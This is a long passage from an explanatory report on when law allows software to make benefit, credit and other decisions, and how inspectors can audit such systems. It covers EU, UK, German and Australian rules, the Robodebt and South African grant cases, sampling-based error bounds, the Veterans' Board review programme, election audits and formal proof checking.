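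The most practical change concerned contracts. If a bank employs loan officers who could assess an application, a customer can argue that automating the decision is not "necessary" for the contract. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that, under the Commission's proposal, the bank could rely on the contract exception even if its loan officers could make the decision.

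The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, first deleted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed the deletion and urged governments not to reopen the subject. But in April 2026 the Council's presidency restored part of the change, according to the Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The ban and its three exceptions stayed, and the loosening moved to a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law. The Council's May draft of the recital added that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

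Many governments also complained that the Commission had not assessed its proposal's effects, particularly on fundamental rights, as the Council of the EU recorded in June. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that negotiations can start only when the European Parliament also has a position, and that the file had drawn more than 1,000 amendments there. Article 22 therefore remains in force unchanged, along with the two rulings. The dispute matters most to banks, insurers and employers. A benefits agency would need a law to authorise its software under either version.

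### Britain and Germany

Britain allows more automated decision-making than the EU does. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed organisations to fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A person who wants a human involved therefore usually has to ask after the decision has been made.

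The old ban still applies, in a narrower form, to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These decisions need either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a law that requires or authorises the decision. If the benefits agency were British, its refusals based on savings would fall under the looser rule and its refusals of disability benefit under the stricter one. An inspector should therefore ask about each type of decision separately.

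Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Applying a fixed savings limit meets the second condition because it requires no judgement, but deciding whether to waive a debt for hardship does not, even if a model could predict very accurately what officials would do.

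A separate provision for German benefit offices, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, lets software decide a case unless there is a reason for an official to handle it individually. The office must also consider relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automated process would miss. This duty addresses the problem with the American form that had no place to record an amputation, but it protects only claimants who know which facts to report.

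### Oversight without a person in each case

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of high-risk systems rather than who makes each decision. Developers must build each system so that people can understand its limits, notice problems, override its outputs and stop it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Council gave final approval to the changes in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

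The Act also has a gap, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A program that compares a bank balance with a savings limit may therefore fall outside Article 14, however many claims it refuses. Simple software can still do serious harm, as it did in the largest scandal in automated benefits so far, which involved little more than division.

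Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a system falls in the upper two of four impact levels. A department determines the level by completing a questionnaire about the system. The United States has no general federal statute on the subject, but a 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI, train its human overseers and offer a way to appeal where appropriate. The Canadian requirement and the US memo are both instructions from the executive to its own departments, so neither can give a department a power that the legislature has withheld.

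Australia mostly authorises automation separately for each government programme. Section 6A of its Social Security (Administration) Act, for example, lets the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions under social security law, and treats the results as that person's own decisions. A tax case, *Pintarich* (2018), shows what can happen without such a provision. An official used a template to generate a letter telling a taxpayer that he could settle his debt with a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office then demanded more interest. The majority of the Federal Court ruled for the tax office, holding that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest.

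A missing legal power can harm the person who relied on an automated decision as well as the authority that made it. If the benefits agency's software awards a housing payment without legal power, the claimant may learn years later that her award was never valid.

### How the rule gets into the machine

Once the law allows software to decide, someone has to check the rule it applies. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three origins for such a rule. Programmers can turn written rules into code, or a model can learn either to imitate past human decisions or to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay.

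Citron's *Technological Due Process* is the classic account of how law changes when programmers turn it into code. Programmers sometimes misread a rule or introduce a bug, and they also have to fill gaps because a computer can't run a vague instruction. If a statute requires "reasonable efforts" to find work and a programmer writes "at least 12 applications a month", she has made a policy that no legislator voted for. An American agency must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but people outside the agency may not notice a rule added in code.

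Citron's main example is Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. Some of these rules denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. An inspector could have found rules like these by comparing the code with the statute, since both are texts.

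When a model imitates past decisions, as an essay-grading system does when it copies human graders, there is no written rule to compare with the law. At the benefits agency, a model might learn from 500,000 claims that caseworkers decided over the last decade. If they wrongly counted a partner's savings, the model will too, even though nobody programmed it to. If Parliament raised the savings limit last April, most of the examples reflect the old law. The model could agree with the caseworkers at a high rate and still have both problems.

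Inspectors can test such a model with invented claims. They take a valid claim, change only the partner's savings and run it again. If the statute counts only the claimant's own savings and the answer changes, the model has learned an unlawful rule. This works best when the inspectors already suspect a particular mistake, because they can't try every combination of facts.

A model that predicts an outcome raises a different problem, because the outcome may not be the fact on which the law bases the decision. Under the agency's statute, for example, the decision depends on what savings a claimant has, but a model trained on past investigations predicts only who is likely to have undeclared savings. The agency might lawfully use the prediction to choose whose bank statements to check, but not to refuse anyone. The training data are also limited, because they include undeclared savings only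 for people investigators chose to look at.

Predictions can also be consistent without a good reason behind them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. American government agencies generally need a rational basis for their rules, while companies are often free to use bad rules. So an unexplained pattern in the data may be a sufficient basis for a private lender's decisions, within the limits of credit and discrimination law, but not for a public authority's.

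### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of software applying an unlawful rule. Payments to students and unemployed people depend on their earnings in each fortnight. From 2016 the welfare department used an automated system to compare claimants' reports of their fortnightly earnings with yearly totals from the tax office, and to find people whose tax records showed more income than they had reported. It sent them requests to explain the discrepancy, sometimes for periods several years earlier. If they didn't reply, or could no longer find their payslips, the system recalculated their benefit as if they had earned the money evenly through the period, and issued a demand to repay the difference.

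In a hypothetical case, a student has no job for half the year and receives the benefit she is entitled to, A$500 a fortnight. She then earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights and claims nothing. Averaging spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, an income of A$1,000 reduces it by A$450. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work, and bills her A$5,850.

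The arithmetic in this example is correct and would pass an audit. But the legal test was what she earned in each fortnight, which cannot be calculated from a yearly total unless her pay was the same every fortnight. Averaging is most misleading for people with casual or seasonal work, who are also likely to move on and off benefits.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way to raise debts might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year still stated that no new legislation was needed. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but after the department automated the work, it sent about 20,000 letters a week.

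The Commonwealth Ombudsman, inspecting from outside, also missed the problem. In April 2017 it criticised the way the department treated people, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. The sums may have been correct given that information, but the department could not establish from it that many of these people owed anything. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

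Claimants also won cases. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in five cases in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted each result but kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and each one settled only the case being heard. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where a loss would have been public, but it did not. Carney's term ended that year, and the government did not reappoint him.

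The scheme ended after claimants reached the Federal Court. Deanna Amato, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged a debt of A$2,754. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded her case.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to return that money and drop the remaining debts, and it paid A$112 million under the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

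Some of the 433,000 people had probably been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones. The department had no legal basis for any debt that rested on averaging alone, even if the debt happened to be correct, so it would be misleading to judge whether Robodebt was tolerable by its error rate.

Section 6A would not have made the scheme lawful, because it lets a computer make only decisions that the head of the department could lawfully make, and she could not lawfully have based a debt on averaging alone. Human sign-off would not have helped if the officials had followed the same instruction. The most useful check, and one of the easiest, would have been to compare the income test in the statute with the formula in the system's specification. This would have shown that the statute used actual fortnightly income, while the formula used an average.

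### When the written rule is itself unlawful

In South Africa, comparing the software with the regulations behind it would not have been enough. The country introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. By August 2026 it was worth R370 a month, about US$23. Regulations passed in April 2022 limited applications to an online system, which checked bank accounts and government databases. In many cases the regulations also made the system's decision final, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026).

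One test of whether an applicant had an income was whether money had come into her bank account. A loan from a cousin counted, and so did money she was holding for a neighbour. The regulations authorised this check, but it did not reliably identify the people the grant was meant to help, those without an income.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in 2023, arguing that the process denied millions of people money they were entitled to. In January 2025 the High Court agreed and declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the constitutional rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in late August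 2026. A different result there would change what the case establishes about the law, but not the fact that a borrowed R500 is not income.

Gaffley reports that the number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, when the government estimated that about 18.3 million were in the target group. He attributes the fall to the new application process. These figures can't be used to work out how many people the software wrongly refused, because the 2022 regulations also changed other conditions of the grant. Still, when the number of recipients fell by almost two-thirds while poverty remained widespread, someone should have asked whether the test was finding people without an income.

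In Australia the software departed from the statute, so an inspector needed to compare the code with the law. In South Africa the software followed the regulations, so an inspector there would also have had to compare the regulations with the Constitution. An inspector cannot stop at the first official document that supports the rule, because a ministry that writes both the regulations and the software specification can make them match even if the regulations are unconstitutional.

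### Questions to answer from documents

Someone judging the benefits agency should be able to answer the following questions from its files, without relying on its managers' accounts.

1. **Which provision lets software make this decision?** The answer should name a section of a law and cover the particular kind of decision. A power to automate awards does not necessarily extend to refusals or debts.
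2. **Whose decision is it in law?** If the statute requires a named officer to form her own view, as it required of the minister in Gerry Adams's case, the agency needs a record that she did.
3. **Where does each rule come from?** The agency should have a table that links every rule in the software to a provision of the law. Any rule without a provision beside it is either a mistake or a policy choice.
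4. **Who made the policy choices?** For a rule like "at least 12 applications a month", there should be a dated approval by someone with the power to set policy, and not just a programmer's note.
5. **What did the model learn from?** If the system uses machine learning, the file should state which decisions or outcomes the developers used, which years they came from and whether the law has changed since.
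6. **Which facts does the law require that the software never receives?** In Australia these were the earnings in each fortnight, and in South Africa the reasons for a deposit.
7. **What happened after the agency lost a case?** A register should give the reason for each loss and list the other claims to which the same reason applies.

The inspector should press hardest on the last question, because an agency can answer it with a reassuring figure. Suppose claimants appealed 2,000 refusals and won 40, all because the software had counted a partner's savings. The success rate is only 2%, but the same fault may affect thousands of people who never appealed. The inspector should read the 40 decisions and check whether the agency changed the rule or only paid the 40 successful claimants.

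The agency may also refuse to show her its legal advice, which lawyer-client confidentiality usually protects. She can still ask when the agency sought advice, whether the lawyers saw the formula, and whether it has changed since. If the agency will not answer those questions, she can take the statute and the specification to her own lawyer. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended that agencies publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, which would make this part of her work much easier.

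## Measuring the error rate by reviewing a sample

The benefits agency's software can misread a bank statement or match a claimant to a stranger's account, even if the law lets it refuse claims and it applies the right rule. The agency knows how many claims it refused, but it doesn't know that 10,000 of those refusals are wrong. Caseworkers would have to redo every claim to find the exact number. If they redo a few thousand chosen at random, they can estimate the number and calculate how far off the estimate might be.

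### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose caseworkers redo n claims and find no errors. If the software's true error rate is p, a randomly chosen claim is right with probability 1 − p, and all n are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By a common convention, a result rules out an error rate at 95% confidence if that rate would produce so good a result no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

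n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1%, the answer is 298.07, so the caseworkers need to review 299 claims. For small error rates, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate.

| Error rate to rule out | Wrong decisions per million at that rate | Claims to redo, with no error found | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 499 hours |
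| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |

The formula does not include the total number of claims, so a sample of 2,995 is about as informative for ten million claims as for one million.

The 95% means that software with an error rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It is often misread as the probability that the software's error rate is below 1%. An agency can undermine the test by repeating it. If it keeps drawing new samples of 299 claims until one has no errors, software with a 1% error rate has about a 22% chance of passing within five tries. The agency therefore has to commit to a sample size, or to a rule for when to stop, before the review begins.

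The formula also assumes that every decision had the same chance of selection. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' disputes over benefits, once failed to meet this condition. According to *VA Disability Benefits* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Board had only recently made sure that its quality sample included decisions from the end of the fiscal year. Those could be the worst decisions of the year if staff hurry to meet annual targets.

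### When reviewers find errors, and when they miss them

Requiring a sample with no errors is a strict test, because software with an error rate of only 0.05% would produce at least one error in 2,995 claims about 78% of the time. Suppose caseworkers redo 3,000 claims and find three errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 0.1%, but a system with a higher rate could also produce so few errors by chance. The error bound is the rate at which three or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time, which is about 0.26%. A million claims could therefore include about 2,600 wrong decisions.

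That bound assumes that caseworkers notice every error. If they notice only 70%, the 0.26% covers only the errors they notice, and the bound for all errors is 0.26% divided by 0.7, or about 0.37%. If they notice only 30%, like the officials in the earlier example with planted claims, the bound rises to about 0.86%. The detection rate is itself an estimate, and the test with 200 planted claims could not rule out a rate as low as 24%, which would raise the bound to about 1.1%. Measuring how many errors caseworkers notice can therefore matter more than having them check another thousand claims.

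Caseworkers can also report errors that aren't there. If they wrongly fault 1% of correct decisions, a sample of 3,000 produces about 30 false errors, far more than the three real ones. The agency can have a second person confirm each reported error, but it should also recheck some of the claims that passed. Otherwise, the second review can only lower the error count.

### What an average hides

Suppose self-employed people make 2% of the agency's claims. A random sample of 3,000 claims will include about 60 of theirs. Even if the software decided all 60 correctly, its error rate for self-employed people could be as high as 4.9%, or about 970 wrong decisions among their 20,000 claims. The agency could still truthfully report a low overall error rate.

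To rule out a 1% error rate among self-employed claims, caseworkers need to review 299 of them. A random sample of all claims would have to include about 14,950 to contain that many. In stratified sampling, the agency instead divides the claims into groups and draws a separate random sample from each, so it can review 300 self-employed claims and 2,700 others.

The combined error rate then needs to weight each group by its share of all claimants. If 15 of the 300 self-employed claims in the sample are wrong (5%) and 27 of the other 2,700 are wrong (1%), the unweighted rate is 42 in 3,000, or 1.4%. But self-employed people make up a tenth of the sample and only a fiftieth of all claimants, so the weighted rate is 1.08%. This step is easy to skip, and GAO found in 2005 that the Veterans' Board had still not corrected the weighting in its accuracy formula.

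The agency should also sample refusals separately from awards. All its errors are among the 200,000 refusals. A random sample of 3,000 from all claims would contain about 600 refusals and 30 errors, which would put the yearly number of errors between roughly 7,000 and 14,000. A random sample of 3,000 refusals would contain about 150 errors and narrow the range to roughly 8,500 to 11,700. The agency would still need to sample awards, because it does not know in advance that they are all correct.

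Dividing the claims into more groups makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If the agency tests 20 groups with 299 claims each, and the true error rate in every group is 1%, an average of one group will pass by luck. Caseworkers can also only group claims by features that somebody recorded. In their report for ACUS, Ho and colleagues suggest over-sampling the issues or circumstances that an agency already suspects of causing errors, but warn that human adjudicators may then take less care over everything else. Software does not have this problem, but the people who maintain it might fix only the faults that the sample can find.

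### Errors too rare to sample

A sample can easily miss rare mistakes that do serious harm. Suppose that in one of every 100,000 claims, a mistaken refusal cuts off a seriously ill person who then loses her home. That is ten people a year, and a sample of 3,000 claims has only a 3% chance of including any of them. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would require reviewing 299,572 claims and finding no such error, which would take about 31 full-time employees. Reviewing every claim would take 104, so sampling loses much of its advantage.

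Looking for these cases directly makes more sense. The agency can list the circumstances in which a wrongful refusal would be disastrous, such as a serious illness combined with rent arrears, and have an official read every refusal that fits before it takes effect. If there are 5,000 a year, that takes 833 hours. It can also work backwards from the harm by checking court eviction records against its own refusals. Neither method produces an error rate for the whole system, and both miss dangers that nobody anticipated, but they are far more likely to find the ten people.

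### Errors that occur together

A bank's data feed fails for one day, and the software wrongly decides all 2,740 claims it handles that day. The error rate for the year is 0.27%. A random sample of 3,000 individual claims would include about eight from that day, and would almost certainly include at least one. If caseworkers instead pick ten days at random for convenience and redo every claim from each, they redo about 27,400 claims, nine times as many, but have less than a 3% chance of picking the bad day.

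Election auditors face the same choice between checking individual ballots and checking whole batches. Stark (2023), a statistician who designs such audits, estimates that confirming an accurately reported presidential result in California would take about 70 ballots if auditors compared individual ballots, and about 26,700 if they compared batches.

Errors can also cluster in time. If the agency installs a software update on 1 June, a fault in it may affect every later claim of a certain type. An error-free sample of last year's claims would not reveal that fault, so caseworkers need to review a new sample from June onwards.

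Checkers can also share weaknesses. If two caseworkers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors get past both. If they learned the job from the same misleading manual, they may miss the same 30%, in which case the second review catches no additional errors but makes the first look more reliable.

### When expert reviewers disagree

All these calculations count errors, so someone has to decide what an error is. Ho and colleagues cite two judges in the same US Social Security office who heard claims from the same population. One granted 89% of the claims and the other granted 19%. If those two judges reviewed the software's decisions, its measured error rate would depend mostly on which judge reviewed each decision.

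*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much can depend on the handling of disputed cases. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She ran the task with eight reasonable set-ups, for example with and without worked examples in the instructions. Accuracy was almost identical across the set-ups, between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. If these had been benefit claims, about a quarter of claimants would have got an answer that depended on a technical choice they never heard about, and nobody could have detected this from the accuracy figure.

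All eight set-ups agreed with each other and disagreed with the human coders on 191 questions. Yorke treats the human labels as a reference that may contain mistakes, so she does not conclude that the model was wrong. The agreement does not show that the model was right either, because all eight set-ups used the same model. Some questions have no single right label. In 2006, for example, an MP asked the prime minister to help women facing violence from their partners, and described a refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five set-ups filed this under law and crime, while the other three set-ups chose social welfare, which is just as sensible.

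When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all the set-ups agreed, the accuracy of her main set-up rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed. The exclusions were also uneven, removing half of the questions about public lands. An agency that drops disputed claims from its sample would likewise improve its figures, and would probably exclude the claimants with the most complicated lives.

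The benefits agency could handle disagreement by having two caseworkers decide each sampled refusal again, without seeing the software's decision or each other's. Suppose that, out of 3,000 refusals, both agree with the software on 2,800, both disagree with it on 60, and they split on 140. If the agency drops the 140, it can report an error rate of 2.1%. If it counts them all as errors, the rate is 6.7%. It should publish the three counts, then have a senior caseworker decide the 140 under a written rule and give reasons.

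Ho and colleagues suggest that the written rule start from whether a court would overturn the decision, because staff respect a standard that comes from outside the agency. They don't think this is always enough. Courts often defer to an agency's findings of fact, so reviewers who only predict what a court would do may pass a decision that got the facts wrong. Someone must also decide how many errors are acceptable. Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services and found that they leave much of this choice to the organisations concerned. One British testing framework gives the example of requiring reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. At the benefits agency, a system that met this threshold could still make nearly 200,000 unacceptable decisions a year.

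### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Veterans' Board began a quality review programme in 1998. Its roughly 90 judges decided some 50,000 cases a year, mostly about disability payments. A computer picked about 5% of draft decisions at random, and a team of experienced lawyers read them before they went out. If the team found a legal error, it wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft. The Board used the results to calculate an accuracy rate, and for more than a decade it reported rates between 91% and 95% to Congress and the public.

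Because cases were selected for review at random, reviewed and unreviewed cases differed only by chance. If review removed errors, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court should have sent them back to the Board less often. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* with nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that review had no appreciable effect on either rate. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office and had come to suspect that its work did not help veterans.

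The accuracy rate was also unreliable. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). The share of defective decisions among all those passed may differ, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal. The court may also send back a decision with the right result because the judge explained it badly. Neither problem affects the comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases, because random selection made the two groups similar.

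The sample was random and large, so the fault lay in what the reviewers counted as errors. In 2002 government auditors complained in *Veterans' Benefits* that the Board was understating its accuracy by counting formatting errors that no court would care about. By 2005 the Board counted only errors that could lead a court to reverse a decision or send it back. That change was reasonable, but the researchers found that reviewers applied the new standard very leniently. The Board was measuring its own accuracy, and the results affected its funding. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* concludes that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. The reviewers also flagged fewer than one draft in ten, which gave judges little to correct and may explain why review changed so little.

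The Board's later figures have the same weakness. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda 2023), GAO testimony to Congress, describes a monthly sample of about 300 drafts. In the 2022 fiscal year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts in the newer of the Board's two appeal systems, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The Board calculates that a year's sampling produces a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. But reviewers counted only errors that the Board calls "undebatable", and only if most of the team and its chief agreed. The margin of error accounts for chance in sampling, but not for the effect of this definition. Meanwhile, the court sent back, in whole or in part, more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed between 2019 and 2022. About three-quarters of the reasons it gave concerned inadequate explanations.

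Curda also found that a single official calculated the accuracy rate, unchecked, and that the Board had lost the original data for two of the four years she examined. Judges could ignore the reviewers' memos, and the Board did not track whether they did. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Board adopted a written procedure in December 2024, a second official now certifies the figures, and judges must state whether they will correct each error. The Board still refuses to study whether its judges decide similar cases alike, saying this could threaten their independence.

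An inspector can use the researchers' method by asking the benefits agency for a list of refusals that caseworkers sampled and passed, and a list of refusals that nobody sampled, then comparing how often each kind is overturned on appeal. If the sampled refusals are overturned at least as often as the others, either the checks are missing the errors that appeals find, or very few refusals contain such errors. Reading a few dozen of the cases overturned on appeal would show which explanation is right.

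### Audits that know when to stop

Election officials who count votes by machine face a narrower problem, which is to check whether the reported winner really won. In a risk-limiting audit, people draw paper ballots at random and read them by eye. They stop once the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and otherwise continue until they have counted every ballot by hand. Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 10%, an audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong result, whether the cause was a bug, a broken scanner or fraud.

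In one kind of audit, officials compare each ballot they draw with the machine's record of that same ballot. For a 10% risk limit, they may stop after n ballots if:

n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) / m

Here m is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. The o terms count ballots on which the machine overstated the winner's lead, by one vote (o₁) or two (o₂), and the u terms count ballots on which it understated the lead.

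Suppose 10,000 people vote, and the machine reports 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The lead is 500 votes, so m is 5%. If the officials find no discrepancies, they can stop after 4.8 / 0.05 = 96 ballots. If they find one ballot marked for the runner-up that the machine recorded as blank, they must check 124. If they find one marked for the runner-up that the machine counted for the winner, which should almost never happen, they must check 236.

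The reasoning is similar to that for the clean sample. A single misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, so the machine could have named the wrong winner only if it misread at least 250 of the 10,000 ballots, or 2.5%. If it had, a random sample of 96 ballots would contain no misread ballots only about 9% of the time. A closer race needs a bigger sample because fewer errors could have changed the result. With a lead of 0.5%, officials would need to check 960 ballots.

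Merced County, California, audited a sample of ballots after its mayoral election in November 2011. The reported lead was 194 votes, with 7,120 ballots cast. The county's machines could not report how they had read each ballot, so a doctoral student wrote software to read scanned images of all the ballots. Its totals gave the same winner. The auditors put the software's readings online before they started, so that anyone could check that nobody altered them later. The four people present then each chose two digits of the starting number for a public random-number program, which picked the ballots to check. All 198 ballots in the sample matched the software's readings, and the audit stopped.

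The method depends on software independence, which means that an undetected change or error in a voting system's software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Paper ballots marked by voters provide this because they give auditors a record that the software did not create. Paperless touchscreen machines do not provide it, and no amount of sampling can make up for that. Lindeman and Stark warn that even an audit of paper ballots may be "mere theater" without good evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots.

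Most offices that automate decisions could test whether their reviews are independent of the software. Caseworkers who redo a claim from the claimant's original bank statement can catch a balance that the software misread, but if they start from the balance the software extracted, they will repeat any misreading and report a match. An inspector should therefore ask which documents the caseworkers open.

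The agency could also copy the rule for stopping. Suppose it wants to rule out an error rate of 0.5% or more in each month's 83,000 decisions, at 95% confidence. If caseworkers redo 598 decisions and find no errors, which takes about 100 hours, they stop. If they find some, they continue under a rule fixed in advance, and if the evidence never becomes strong enough, they redo the whole month, which takes about 13,800 hours. The prospect of that much work gives managers a good reason to fix faults early. The parallel with elections is imperfect, because a few misread ballots do no harm if the right person takes office, while a month that passes the agency's test could still include some 400 wrong decisions, each of which matters to the person it concerns.

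### Using error bounds to decide what to automate

An agency can also use error bounds to choose which cases to give to software. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tried this with data on American kidney transplants. Coordinators offer a deceased donor's kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority. The kidney deteriorates while they work down the list, and in 2023 nearly 30% of recovered kidneys were never transplanted. Coordinators sometimes skip patients to place a kidney quickly, which may save the kidney but is unfair to those patients.

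The researchers trained two models on past offers to predict whether a kidney would be accepted within the first 100 offers. Each model consists of readable rules about the donor, and each rule comes with a 99% interval for the share of such kidneys that are accepted that early. The researchers judged losing a kidney to be twice as bad as skipping the normal order needlessly, so coordinators should keep to the order if the chance of early acceptance is above two-thirds and skip it if the chance is below. A model recommends an action only if the whole interval is above or below two-thirds. For one group of healthy kidneys the interval ran from 91.8% to 93.9%, so they stay in the normal order. For another it ran from 48.6% to 71.0%, so the model made no recommendation.

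At least one of the two models made a recommendation, and the other did not contradict it, for 20,181 of 21,574 test kidneys. The rest would go to a person. The researchers then had an AI agent compare the 113 rules behind the recommendations with medical research. The agent would have kept 62 rules, sent 43 to doctors and reconsidered eight that may reflect outdated practice. After this hypothetical audit, 17,471 kidneys remained eligible for automation. No clinician carried out the audit, and nobody allocated a real kidney this way. But reading 113 rules is far less work than reading 20,181 cases, and it can expose poor practices that the models learned from past decisions.

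Eligible decisions can still often be wrong. Where both models agreed, their recommendation matched what later happened to the kidney 84.9% of the time. Where only one was sure, it matched about 57% or 61% of the time, depending on the model. These figures are low because the intervals describe groups. If 75% of a certain kind of kidney are accepted early, and the interval is 70% to 80%, keeping to the order is clearly the better policy for that group, but it will be wrong for one kidney in four. That may be acceptable when nobody can know the outcome in advance, but it is much harder to defend when someone could find the answer by checking a document such as a bank statement.

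The benefits agency could sort its claims in a similar way, using measured errors instead of predictions. Suppose it will automate a type of claim only if the error bound is below 0.5%. Caseworkers redo 2,995 claims from people with a single bank account and find no errors, so the bound is 0.1% and the agency automates those claims. They also redo 500 claims involving joint accounts and find four errors. The estimated error rate is 0.8% and the bound is about 1.8%, so those claims go back to officials until the agency has found the fault, fixed it and drawn a new sample.

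## Using machines to check every output

A sample of 3,000 claims leaves 997,000 that nobody has rechecked. The benefits agency could use other software to check those too, in three main ways. A formal check confirms that a decision follows from written rules. A cryptographic proof lets outsiders confirm that the agency applied one fixed rule to everyone, even if the rule is secret. An AI reviewer reads the claim and the decision much as a caseworker would. All three can pass a wrong refusal, so the agency needs to know exactly what each one certifies.

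### Formal checks

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal AI model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains that about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A proof in Lean spells out every step. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it, so it doesn't matter if the author is careless or an AI. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. If OpenAI's model had written the faulty step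 in Lean, the kernel would have rejected it.

The agency could split its work in the same way, with a large program that decides claims and a small one that checks them. Suppose the savings limit is 16,000. For each refusal, the large program writes out its derivation: the claimant has 18,400, that is more than 16,000, and nobody with more than the limit qualifies. The small program contains only the rules and tests whether each line follows. It could be short enough for a lawyer and a programmer to read together in a day. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) points out that an error in the program that finds an answer can then make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass.

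Programmers can also prove that the deciding software has a certain property for every possible input. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes this technique, called software verification. A proof that the software never refuses anyone for savings below the limit would cover claims nobody has made yet, which no sample can do. No method works on every program, so it helps to write the software with the proof in mind. The paper also warns that such a proof shows only that a program matches its specification. The specification could still be unlawful or bad policy.

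### Checking what the proof is about

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although it will reject any proof of it. A mistake that left the statement true but easier to prove than the intended one would be worse.

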